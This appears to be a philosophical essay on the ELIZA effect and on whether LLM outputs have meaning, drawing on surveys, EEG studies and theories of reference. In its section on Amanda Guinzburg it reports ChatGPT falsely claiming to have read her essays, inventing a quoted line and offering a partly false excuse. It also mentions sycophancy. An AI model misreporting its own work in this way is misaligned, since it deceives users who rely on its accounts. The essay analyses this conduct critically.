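The next time a sentence fits the same pattern, the program uses the next reply on the list, "Does it please you to believe I am", so users seldom see the same words twice in a row. None of this depends on what "helpful" means. Weizenbaum illustrated this with a rule that turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH".

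The script ranks some keywords above others. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody", and "everybody" ranks higher because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have a specific person in mind. The program can therefore ask, "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it prints something like "Please go on" or returns to a remark it stored earlier. The largest keyword list anyone had tried by then had about 50 entries.

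Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a therapist because a therapist can plausibly act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", she will assume he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made similar assumptions, which supplied the knowledge the program lacked.

### How users reacted

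Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some users "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He concluded that an illusion of understanding was easy to create, and he thought this was dangerous because people might also trust the judgement of a machine that seemed to understand them. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he added the story that people still tell about the program. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room.

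By 1976 Weizenbaum was using much stronger language. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his remark that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He never published a count of how many users reacted this way, and his instructions encouraged them to play along. Before a first session he told each user to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend to be talking to one, and never to leave that role. He found that ELIZA's replies quickly got worse when users did leave it.

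The secretary may have asked her employer to leave the room simply because she was typing something private. Someone writing in a diary might do the same without thinking that the diary understands her.

The Eliza Archaeology project found earlier versions of the famous sample conversation, in which a young woman complains that her boyfriend made her come to the session, with different wording. It also found hand-edited records which indicate that Weizenbaum tidied the text for publication. The published version reads smoothly, but Weizenbaum pointed out that each reply except the last responds only to the remark just before it, so readers who sense a therapist following the conversation are supplying the continuity themselves.

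The digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin argued on the blog Grand Text Auto (2008) that ELIZA's illusion of understanding tends to break down as people interact with the program, unless what they can do is severely limited. He compared ELIZA with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose subjects asked a supposed therapist questions and received only yes or no answers. Because the answers gave them so little information, the subjects could keep believing that something much more complex was happening.

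The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the effect its standard definition in 1995, describing it as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols, especially words, that computers have put together. His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" at the end of a transaction. A naive customer might think the machine was grateful, when it was only displaying a programmed message.

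The phrase "than is warranted" makes the ELIZA effect a mistake by definition. That label is uncontroversial for ELIZA and for cash machines. Whether a user has credited an LLM with too much depends on what the LLM actually has, which is already the subject of the dispute about model beliefs. Weizenbaum thought the crucial test of understanding was whether something could draw valid conclusions from what it was told. ELIZA failed badly because it discarded nearly everything users typed. LLMs often pass tests of that kind, so showing that their users are under an illusion takes more argument than it did for ELIZA in 1966. Researchers can still study people's tendency to credit machines with understanding without settling the dispute about LLMs.

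### Understanding, accepting and crediting a mind

A reader may understand a sentence from a program, believe it, and credit the program with a mind. The ELIZA effect concerns only the last of these.

Suppose a chatbot outputs "Toledo has 850,000 inhabitants". A reader who knows the city suspects an extra zero and doesn't believe the sentence. She still understands it, since she could hardly doubt the figure without knowing what it measured. A customer who reads "Your balance is 40 euros" on a cash machine both understands the sentence and believes it. He decides not to eat out, but he doesn't suppose that the machine has any thoughts about his finances.

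*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) cites the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days. He gave GPT-5 the details, got almost a dozen suggestions, all real, and enrolled his children in one. He could check the suggestions because the names in the output referred to actual camps. Klein wrote that GPT-5 "found" the options, but as Stone and Stojnić note, people also say that a test found something. He added that it felt like an actual assistant, which is closer to the ELIZA effect, but he didn't need that feeling to find out whether the camps existed.

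A user can also credit a program with a mind without believing its output, as when someone accuses a chatbot of lying. Most of DOCTOR's replies were questions, which aren't true or false, so users who felt that it understood them usually had no statement to believe.

This distinction is harder to draw for sentences about the program itself. When DOCTOR printed "I am sorry to hear you are depressed", believing the sentence literally meant crediting the program with sorrow, but a reader could still understand it without believing it.

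### Amanda Guinzburg's essays

In early June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a query to a literary agent. The output included an invitation to send the pieces. When she asked how it would know which were the strongest, the reply was that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would".

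Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to one essay, and it lavishly praised "a stunning piece". According to Stone and Stojnić, it had not retrieved the essay. As the compliments continued, Guinzburg grew suspicious and asked whether it was actually reading her work, because its last response had left out Madonna and Instagram. ChatGPT replied that it was reading "every word" and praised a line describing Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". She answered that she had written no such line.

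ChatGPT then produced an apology and an explanation that it could usually read essays on the website Medium but had been unable to open one on Substack. Stone and Stojnić report that it had not read the Medium essays either, so the explanation was partly false too.

Guinzburg could be misled only because she took the words in their ordinary sense. She understood "them" to refer to her essays, and "reading" to mean that the system was going through their text. She caught the error by reading the same way, when the output attributed a line to her essay that she knew wasn't there. If she had treated the output as a string of marks with no truth condition, she would have had nothing to compare with her essay. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) held that readers' comprehension of such text is an illusion, but even someone who accepts this can agree that she had to give the words their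 usual meaning to be taken in.

Stone and Stojnić extend the point to common complaints about chatbots. A critic who calls a reply sycophantic has to know what it says about the user's work or opinions. To call it a "hallucination", the usual term for plausible but invented information, she has to identify its claim and find it false. They stress that treating output as meaningful does not mean endorsing it.

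They also think that ChatGPT seems designed to encourage the ELIZA effect, and the conversation gives them good reason to. DOCTOR's users had to imagine a sympathetic listener behind a few stock questions, whereas ChatGPT gave Guinzburg a plain-English description of a careful reader with an eye for voice and structure. The ordinary meaning of the output helped to produce the mistaken picture of the system.

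Guinzburg could have been misled without crediting ChatGPT with a mind. People say that a scanner reads a barcode or that a program reads a file without implying that either has a mind. A software engineer who understood "reading" in this sense, and was sure that ChatGPT had no inner life, would also have been misled, because the text of the essay never reached the system. Even after Guinzburg stopped trusting the output, she could understand the apology as easily as she had understood the compliments.

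### Which mental states people attribute to ChatGPT

Weizenbaum's anecdotes and Guinzburg's screenshots each concern a few people, but psychologists have since asked larger samples what they think LLMs are capable of. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, recruited US adults in July and August 2024, balanced by age and gender to match the census, and analysed the answers of 410. Each participant rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a scale from 1 to 100, where 1 meant it clearly had none. They then rated its capacity for 20 other mental states, ten related to intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

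About 43% of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, and the other 57% allowed at least some possibility of it. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey 13 months earlier, only 33% gave the lowest rating. The 57% figure overstates how convinced people were, because it includes anyone who chose 2 instead of 1, and the median rating was just 6. Participants rated ChatGPT much higher on mental states related to intelligence, with an average of 59, than on those related to experience, with an average of 12.

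Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants' answers and was right about 62% of the time, no better than the participants' first answers. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

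Participants who rated ChatGPT's consciousness higher did not take its advice more often, as they should have if people accepted its statements because they took it for a conscious being. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10, where 0 means no relationship), and a further analysis found strong evidence against a positive one. Higher ratings for experience went with less advice-taking, and higher ratings for intelligence went with much more. Yet participants who rated its consciousness higher reported more trust in ChatGPT's advice in general, so their reported trust didn't match their behavior.

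These results support the distinction between accepting a sentence and crediting its producer with feelings, but they are less helpful on whether readers set belief aside. Belief was not among the 20 mental states, but "knowing" was, and it belonged to the group whose ratings correlated with taking advice. Perhaps many participants took ChatGPT's advice because they thought it knew the answer. But a rating of its capacity to know things may reflect only how reliable someone expects it to be, and people can form an opinion when asked for one that they didn't have while reading. Participants had to choose a number for each mental state, so a reader with no view on whether ChatGPT knows anything might have picked 50, 1, or whatever number felt least committal.

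What people say outside experiments is similarly hard to interpret. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. The habit was most robust when the systems produced language and responded to what users did. This finding fits the ELIZA effect, but it also fits a harmless way of talking, as when a driver says her car doesn't want to start. Polite behaviour is equally ambiguous. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, describe a study by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which people rated a computer's performance more favourably when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on another computer or on paper. This may be a social reflex that doesn't depend on thinking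 the computer has feelings.

### Reading the same words under different labels

A better way to study how readers interpret a text is to keep the words the same and change only who readers think wrote it. Rao, Wu and Cai did this with irony. When a friend replies "You ate so healthily!" to someone who has eaten fried chicken all day, the literal meaning contradicts the facts, and the listener has to decide whether the friend was being ironic or had misunderstood.

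The researchers recruited native Mandarin speakers with an average age of 23 and analysed the results of 59. Each participant read 160 short written dialogues while electrodes recorded their brain's electrical activity. Forty of the replies were ironic in context and 40 were literal. For example, the remark about healthy eating was literal when it came after someone said that they had eaten salad all day. The other 80 dialogues were neutral fillers. For 30 participants, the replies supposedly came from a person. The other 29 saw the same materials but thought that the replies came from an AI companion. The researchers had written all the replies in advance.

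In a later task, participants first judged whether the literal meaning of each reply fitted the preceding statement. If it didn't, they classified the reply as irony, a misunderstanding, politeness or something else. Those who thought an AI had produced the replies chose irony significantly less often. Their brain responses to irony were also weaker about 200 milliseconds after the critical word and again from about 500 milliseconds. Researchers associate the later response, the P600, with the effort of rejecting a literal reading and working out what the speaker intended.

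Rao and colleagues conclude that people adopt only a "partial intentional stance" towards AI, meaning that they are less ready to treat its words as deliberate than a person's. In Grice's terms, the label affected what participants concluded about speaker meaning. They had to grasp the sentence meaning first, because they needed to know what the remark about healthy eating meant to notice that it clashed with the fried chicken. The experiment therefore fits the view that readers can understand an LLM's words while being cautious about the intentions behind them.

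It doesn't show that participants ignored the producer's mind altogether. Some still classified the AI's replies as ironic, and even "misunderstanding" usually implies that somebody has got the wrong idea. Only the option for other reasons allowed for the view that the program had produced an unsuitable sentence. The task also required participants to diagnose each odd reply, whereas someone looking up a train time can ignore the producer's intentions.

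Rao and colleagues summarise earlier work by the same group on ordinary mistakes. When readers thought that an LLM had written a text, nonsensical content produced a weaker N400, a response at about 400 milliseconds that is usually larger when a word is hard to fit into its context. Grammatical errors produced a stronger P600. Rao and colleagues suggest that readers expect LLMs to be unreliable about facts but precise about grammar. Readers can have these expectations without any view about whether LLMs have beliefs. A commuter may expect a departure board to show the wrong platform now and then but never to misspell a town's name, without thinking that the board believes anything.

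Readers also compare an output with the world very quickly. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) examined brain responses to AI-generated descriptions. When a description didn't match what people saw or expected, the N400 response indicated that they found its meaning harder to integrate. People don't need to attribute beliefs to the model to make this comparison.

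## How words could keep their meaning without a believing speaker

Ana read her chatbot's sentence about the last train as English, and Guinzburg caught an invented quotation by taking ChatGPT's words at face value. Neither case proves that the sentences really had the meanings their readers gave them. Stone and Stojnić set out the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The outputs of chatbots are meaningful.
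2. An output is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

These three claims cannot all be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject the first in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Cappelen and Dever reject the third in *Going Whole Hog*, where they attribute a full set of mental states to ChatGPT. A reader who sets belief aside wants to keep the first claim without taking a view on the third, which she can do only if the second is false.

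The way developers train chatbots gives the third claim some support. They reward a program for texts that human raters tend to prefer, and the reward need not favour any particular proposition. Stone and Stojnić imagine a sycophantic program whose user asks which of two answers is right and says she thinks it's the first. The program outputs "Yes, it's the first" if the first is right and "Yes, it's the second" if the second is right. Its training has favoured the word "yes" regardless of what "yes" conveys, whereas Grice's speaker wants a hearer to believe something in particular.

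The designers' intentions could explain what an older program's output means. Engineers decide which words a railway station's sign will display for which data, so the sign means what they intended. Nobody made such decisions for an LLM. When ChatGPT's output called Guinzburg's essays "those pieces", no engineer had chosen that phrase for them. If the phrase had its usual meaning, that meaning must have come from something other than the designers' intentions.

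### Saying something one did not mean

Stone and Stojnić think the second claim is false even of people. Suppose a doctor wants a nurse to give Mary, the patient in Room 9, her medication at six o'clock. His watch shows four. He points at the room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He doesn't know that Mary has swapped rooms with another patient, Jane, or that his watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven. The doctor had neither Jane nor seven o'clock in mind, but the nurse can fairly say she followed his instructions. In another example, he accidentally sends her a text message he wrote for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If she then tests a patient at four, it would be bizarre to tell her that the message meant nothing.

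A defender of the second claim can reply that the doctor did intend to say something in English. His mistakes show that words can express something other than what a speaker wants to get across, which followers of Grice can accept. They don't show that words could have a meaning with no intention behind them. Stone and Stojnić therefore turn from whole messages to how a speaker comes to produce one word rather than another.

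The letters "racket" spell two English words. The word for sports equipment goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the word for a loud noise began as an imitation of the sound. The philosopher David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines which of the two she has uttered. Slips of the tongue are a problem for this view, because a speaker can intend one word and produce another. According to psychologists who study speech, a concept activates the matching entry in a speaker's mental store of words, and the activation spreads to the entries for related words. The most active entry is selected, and later stages supply its grammar and sounds. Sometimes the wrong entry is selected, and a person who wants to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat".

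A word spoken by mistake still has its normal meaning. Suppose a quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but instead says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because she has said something false. Her slip does not make "rats" mean cats, and the judges would not call her answer meaningless.

Stone and Stojnić conclude that which word a speaker has produced depends on which vocabulary entry the speaker's language system selected and on that entry's history. A token of "racket" is the word for sports equipment if the selected entry traces back through a chain of users to the coining of that word. Once a speaker has produced the word, it has its conventional meaning. A wave that leaves the shape of "Spain" in the sand has not produced a word, because it has not selected an entry from any vocabulary.

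On this account, a program can output English words without intending anything, as long as it selects items with the right kind of history. It doesn't have to take part in the conventions of English as people do. Stone and Stojnić compare it to a chess program. People are entitled to interpret a chess program's output as moves because its designers built it to act in accordance with the rules of chess, even though the program has no intention of following them.

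### How context changes a word's vector

Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that an LLM selects words at all. Many of its tokens are fragments with no meaning of their own, and the program converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. They point out that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that the information that would separate the two meanings is lost before the program has computed anything.

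This is correct about the vector that an LLM starts with. Systems from the early 2010s had no others, and Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses "bank" to explain the limitation: those systems represented the word identically in texts about rivers and texts about money. The transformer, the design on which today's LLMs are based, changes the vector to suit the context. It does so in four steps:

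1. The program looks up the starting vector for each token.
2. It compares the token it is working on with each token in the context and gives each pair a score. The scores become weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the vectors of the context tokens in proportion to their weights. If the weights are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the vectors are v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, the new vector is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …
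4. It does this many times in parallel, with different ways of comparing tokens, and then repeats the whole procedure in layer after layer.

If "river" and "muddy" have large weights for "bank", they shift its vector in one direction, while "loan" and "interest" would shift it in another. Training determines which features of tokens the program compares, so the weights can come to depend on grammar as well as subject matter.

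Stone and Stojnić describe how training would separate the two senses of "racket". Early in training, the vectors for different occurrences of the word vary slightly and at random. The program makes better predictions if some of them move towards a region that makes "tennis", "serve" and "love" more probable nearby, and others move towards a region that does the same for "din", "awful" and "banging". After enough training, the vectors form two separate groups. Research on transformer models has found strong evidence that they encode fine-grained word senses in this way. Word fragments are less of a problem than they look, because human listeners also have to find the words in an unbroken stream of sound, where "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it".

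Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection therefore fails as a claim about what information an LLM has available. A weaker form could survive, because two groups of vectors show that the program treats two uses of "racket" differently but don't by themselves show that each group is an entry in a vocabulary like a person's. Stone and Stojnić admit that finding out which item an LLM has selected is not straightforward. They also allow that an LLM sometimes malfunctions and outputs a different word from the one it appears to have produced, or no word.

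A history isn't enough to settle who a pronoun refers to, because "she" applies to different people on different occasions. Many philosophers say the speaker's intention determines which person is meant. Stone and Stojnić think rules of language do this too. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the pronoun refers to Phil if the second half reports a result of the first, and to Stanley if the two halves describe similar acts. They argue that hearers follow a rule here rather than guess at intentions, and support this with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." With normal intonation, people hear this as a mistake about Reagan's sex. If they were looking for the most sensible thing the speaker could have had in mind, they would take "her" to mean Thatcher.

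The example is good evidence that grammar restricts what a pronoun can refer to. But the rules still allow two readings of the sentence about Phil, and something has to determine which is right on a given occasion. When a person says the sentence, the natural candidate is what she had in mind. For an LLM, Stone and Stojnić need a fact about how the program organised the two clauses, and nobody has shown how to identify such a fact from the program's vectors.

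### Luke, Peano and the ants

Names are the clearest example of how little a speaker has to know for their words to have meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a picnic at which ants crawl through the sand in a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", just as a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

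All Luke knows of Giuseppe Peano comes from a one-sentence article that made the same mistake as his message. The message is a false statement about Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If names referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, the message would be a true statement about Gödel. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen take this explanation from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1970s that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, a view known as externalism.

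Suppose a developer trains an LLM on the sentence that Luke read, and it outputs "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Sceptics object that an LLM receives only strings of symbols and has never encountered anything the symbols stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in its training texts have histories that connect them to people and things, whether or not the LLM has access to those histories. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either, and he is wrong about the person it connects the name to.

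This reply leaves open whether an LLM belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think that is the crucial question and don't claim to have answered it. They do observe that LLMs use language in ordinary ways and seem more like Luke than like the ants. To show that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference, they describe Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber and gradually learns to exchange messages through a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. Most people would accept that when Izzy writes "Peano", he is referring to Peano. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so his case doesn't help settle whether reference also requires intentions.

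### Kripke's condition on passing on a name

Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she breaks the chain that connects her use of it to the emperor. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam set a similar condition. To use "water" as others do, a speaker must intend it to apply to the same kind of stuff as theirs. An LLM that cannot have such intentions would fail both conditions, even if the words in its training texts were properly connected to the things they refer to.

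Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the condition must be easy to meet. Children refer to people by name without thinking about reference or linguistic communities, so Kripke can require at most an implicit intention to use the word as others do. They leave open whether LLMs have even that. Their reply is fair to Kripke, but it does little to help a reader who wants to set attitudes aside, because the meaning of what she reads would still depend on an unanswered question about the LLM's mind.

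In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Steffen Koch proposed a substitute for the speaker's intention. In Kripke's account, a person's intention ensures that their later uses of a name continue the earlier ones. Koch argued that an LLM's design ensures the same continuity, because developers build it to apply words just as its training texts apply them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on the website nonsite.org, rejects this argument on the ground that an LLM processes those texts only as data about which words follow which, never as sentences about anyone. Similarly, if a researcher counted how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, the fact that Kant was expressing propositions would not affect her count.

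The comparison understates what training achieves. An LLM can continue a paragraph about Kant, using "Kant" where people who write about him would use it, which nobody could do from a count of the word "and". The essay also concedes that the trained program has implicitly absorbed a semantics, and that the meaning of its output depends on people having written the training texts intentionally. Its remaining disagreement with Koch is narrower and concerns whether this dependence amounts to a chain of the kind Kripke described.

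Stone and Stojnić reject Kripke's condition. On their view, the aardvark's owner has coined a second word with the same spelling, just as English has two words spelled "racket", rather than giving an old name a new meaning. This explains why nobody can use "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" to report both the emperor's defeat and the aardvark's dirty coat. An LLM that outputs "Napoleon" in a paragraph about Waterloo has selected a word it acquired from texts about the emperor, and on their account that is enough for the word to refer to him. Cases in which an LLM does introduce a new name are harder for them to explain.

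### Where the information came from

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defended a bolder externalism four years before they argued that ChatGPT has a mind. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, but she learns nothing when the bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections. With a simple program that tests for prime numbers, the code would show what makes its output about primes. The program outputs "5009 is a prime number" after checking that 5009 can't be divided evenly by any smaller number from 2 upwards, which is the definition of a prime.

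Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is looking in the wrong place. Examining the threads and molecules of a dollar bill would never reveal what makes it valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. They argue that the meaning of SmartCredit's output likewise depends on the system's history and surroundings, such as the millions of human credit assessments on which the bank trained it. They also think philosophers have built their theories of reference too closely around human beings, and they set out to remove from those theories the features that matter only for creatures with eyes, ears and evolutionary histories.

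For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans. People collect information under a name, as if in a file, and the name refers to the dominant source of that information, even if much of it is false. Evans used this to explain how a name can come to refer to someone new. A youth nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for the youth and call him Turnip. At first they are saying false things about the youth. As they see more of the newcomer, he becomes the source of most of what they associate with the name, and eventually it refers to him. In Cappelen and Dever's version for machines, a system can refer to an object if that object is the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training, even if the system has no beliefs about the object.

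Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad, but an LLM has one vector for the name. If its training texts mention many of these men, perhaps no single man is the dominant source. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be talking about the boxer.

Vectors that change with context answer part of this objection. The vector for "Muhammad" in a text about title fights will differ from its vector in a text about the origins of Islam. This helps less with an ordinary bank customer whom no training text discusses, but the chatbot received his name along with his income and debts, and he is the source of that information. Cappelen and Dever's principle covers only what a system receives in training. Yet in their own example the details about Lucie arrive with her application, so they have good reason to extend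 the principle to information received in use. If nothing in the training or the conversation singles out a particular Muhammad, there may be no fact about whom the output refers to, whereas a human speaker's intention could still settle the matter.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have a deeper worry. Everything has causes, and most effects do not represent their causes, so reference must require more than a dominant source. Cappelen and Dever add that interpreters should choose the relation that gives them the most knowledge. For example, a system that began by forecasting the American economy might gradually rely more on data from California, until its forecasts fit California better than the country. Whether "the economy" in its output now refers to California would depend partly on whether its users care more about precision or breadth. This makes the theory flexible but also makes an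 output's meaning depend on its audience, and someone who wanted to know what the sentence itself meant may feel that the theory answers a different question.

### Meaning by copying

If a photocopier reproduces a page about Shakespeare, the name on the copy refers to Shakespeare, though the machine has no thoughts about him. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald build on this comparison in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, where they distinguish basic meaning from derived meaning. Words have basic meaning when an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions produces them. Other tokens have derived meaning because they are causally connected to words with basic meaning. No one needs to supervise this connection, so if a page blows into a faulty photocopier and the machine copies it by accident, the copy is still about Shakespeare.

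LLMs produce sentences nobody has written before, which is an obvious difficulty for explaining their meaning by copying. To see what copying can and cannot explain, Lederman and Mahowald consider much simpler programs. One picks single words at random from its training texts and prints them in a row. Each word is a kind of copy and keeps its meaning. Almost all the strings will be gibberish, but very rarely the program will print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". They judge that this string means nothing as a whole, because the words are in that order only by luck.

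Another program takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with a name from its training texts. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps no one has ever said it, but it is meaningful. The program takes the words and the pattern that combines them from different sources, and it reliably preserves both.

For an LLM the pattern has to be more than grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. They then offer a rough test of whether a program is causally sensitive to this property:

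- If its training texts were intelligible, would it reliably produce intelligible text?
- If its training texts were not intelligible, would it reliably fail to?

LLMs seem to pass both parts. Nearly all of their output is intelligible, and an LLM trained on gibberish would output gibberish. The test is about what the whole process preserves, so it doesn't matter that an LLM works with fragments of words. A photocopier responds only to light and dark patches, but its copies are still copies of words. The output doesn't have to be true either, since the chatbot's wrong departure time was as intelligible as the right one would have been.

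Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language, English*, which has the same sentences as English but gives them very different meanings. Suppose the people who wrote an LLM's training texts had all used English*. The texts would have the same statistics, so the LLM would end up with the same internal settings and produce the same outputs. They conclude that LLMs respond to statistical patterns that merely accompany intelligibility rather than to intelligibility itself.

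The example needs to vary intelligibility, but it doesn't, because texts in English* are perfectly intelligible to people who speak English*. A program that responds to intelligibility should therefore keep producing sensible-looking sentences, as this one does. If derived meaning exists, those sentences would mean whatever their words mean in English*. That would be no stranger than a photocopier producing identical sheets from an English page and an English* page, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meanings of their originals.

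Putnam makes the same point about people with his Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen also use. On Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on the two planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water" and draw the same conclusions from them. But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because that is what each community has used it for. If two people with the same beliefs can mean different things by a word, two LLMs with identical settings can too.

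Hattiangadi and Schoubye also raise a dilemma about the word "understand" in the definition of intelligibility. If a reader can understand a string without agreeing with its producer about what it means, then every string is intelligible, because any string can be understood according to some possible language. If understanding does require agreement, nobody understands an LLM's output, since the LLM meant nothing by it. Lederman and Mahowald can answer the first half by pointing out that their definition concerns English in particular, and that the training texts connect the output with English. The second half is not a problem for a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, because readers agree with Carson, not the machine, about what the text means. It is a more serious problem for a sentence that no one has written, because there is no author to agree with. The derived meaning of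 such a sentence has to come from what many writers meant by its words and constructions, so the comparison with photocopying is weakest here.

### Thermostats, banks and swamps

After rejecting Koch's chains, the nonsite.org essay tries to ground the meaning of an LLM's output in the LLM's purpose. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" has no intentions, but its makers designed it to state the temperature, and when it works as they intended, what it displays is true. The essay applies this to LLMs using Millikan's notion of a proper function, which is what something is supposed to do because of how it came about. A heart is supposed to pump blood even if a particular heart fails. An LLM's designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, so its answers are true or false.

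The essay's other example is a father and son who are both called Samuel and share an email account. Their bank sends messages that begin "Message for SAMUEL". Each message is for one man in particular, though no one at the bank was thinking of either when the computer sent it. A standing arrangement between the bank and its customers is enough to determine which Samuel the name refers to.

The bank's "Samuel" comes from a form that one of the men filled in, and the program copies the name from his record into his message. The thermostat similarly has a sensor. In each case the designers decided what would control the words, and Stone and Stojnić say this is missing from LLMs. A general purpose of giving true answers cannot fill the gap by itself, because someone must already know what "The last train to Toledo leaves at 21:50" means to know whether it fulfils that purpose. The purpose is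 more useful for explaining why a false answer counts as a failure of the product, much as a thermostat has failed if it shows 70 degrees in a freezing room.

Lederman and Mahowald give another reason for doubt. Suppose one team builds an LLM to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same LLM as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's copy could produce meaningful text. Someone who explains meaning by design purpose might accept this result, since the first team's program wasn't built to state anything. But if an engineer on that team asks her copy for the capital of Spain and it outputs the same sentence as the chatbot, few people would say that only the chatbot's sentence was about Madrid.

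A machine that came into existence by accident would have neither a history nor a purpose. Davidson's Swampman was a chance replica of a human being, and the nonsite.org essay imagines an LLM that arises in the same way, without developers or training texts. The essay concludes that such a program would not be stating truths. Stone and Stojnić's theory implies the same, because the program's words would have no connection to anyone's earlier use of them. So does the copying account, because there would be no originals. Yet the accidental LLM would give the same answers as a normal one, and a user who consulted it about trains would do equally well.

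Those who think meaning depends on history can compare this case with Cappelen and Dever's dollar bill. If lightning assembled a perfect duplicate of a banknote, a shopkeeper would accept it and no laboratory could detect the difference, but no bank would have issued it, so origins can matter even when nobody can detect them. A critic may answer that people have practical reasons to care who issues money, while a reader who checks an LLM's answers has no similar reason to care where the LLM came from. The case therefore shows that an output could, at least in theory, be useful to a reader without having meaning. It gives no reason to doubt that the outputs of actual LLMs have meaning, since those LLMs have both designers and a great many human sentences in their history.

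### Names that nobody used before

Lederman and Mahowald found a harder problem in what real LLMs can do. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts about them. The output described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to the revolutionary Maximilien Robespierre. But no one had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name could not have inherited this reference from the training texts. In a second example, even the things named are new, because an LLM draws a picture out of typed characters, names the parts and then uses those names to describe the picture.

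If the model has no intentions, the reference must depend on some human being's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and find a difficulty with each:

| Whose intentions? | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| People who rated outputs during later training | Models without that training also produce apparently meaningful text, and could probably invent names too. |
| The designers | Two teams could build the same LLM for different purposes. |
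| The person who wrote the prompt | The same prompt might reach the model by chance, as one of many random strings. |
| The reader | Readers can draw information from noises that have no linguistic meaning. |

They illustrate the last difficulty with a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before a rainy day, in a way that sounds like "rain". An English speaker could use the croak to learn about tomorrow's weather, but the frog has not said anything in English. This is a problem for Cappelen and Dever's proposal that interpreters should choose whatever reading gives them the most knowledge, since the proposal would apparently give the croak a meaning.

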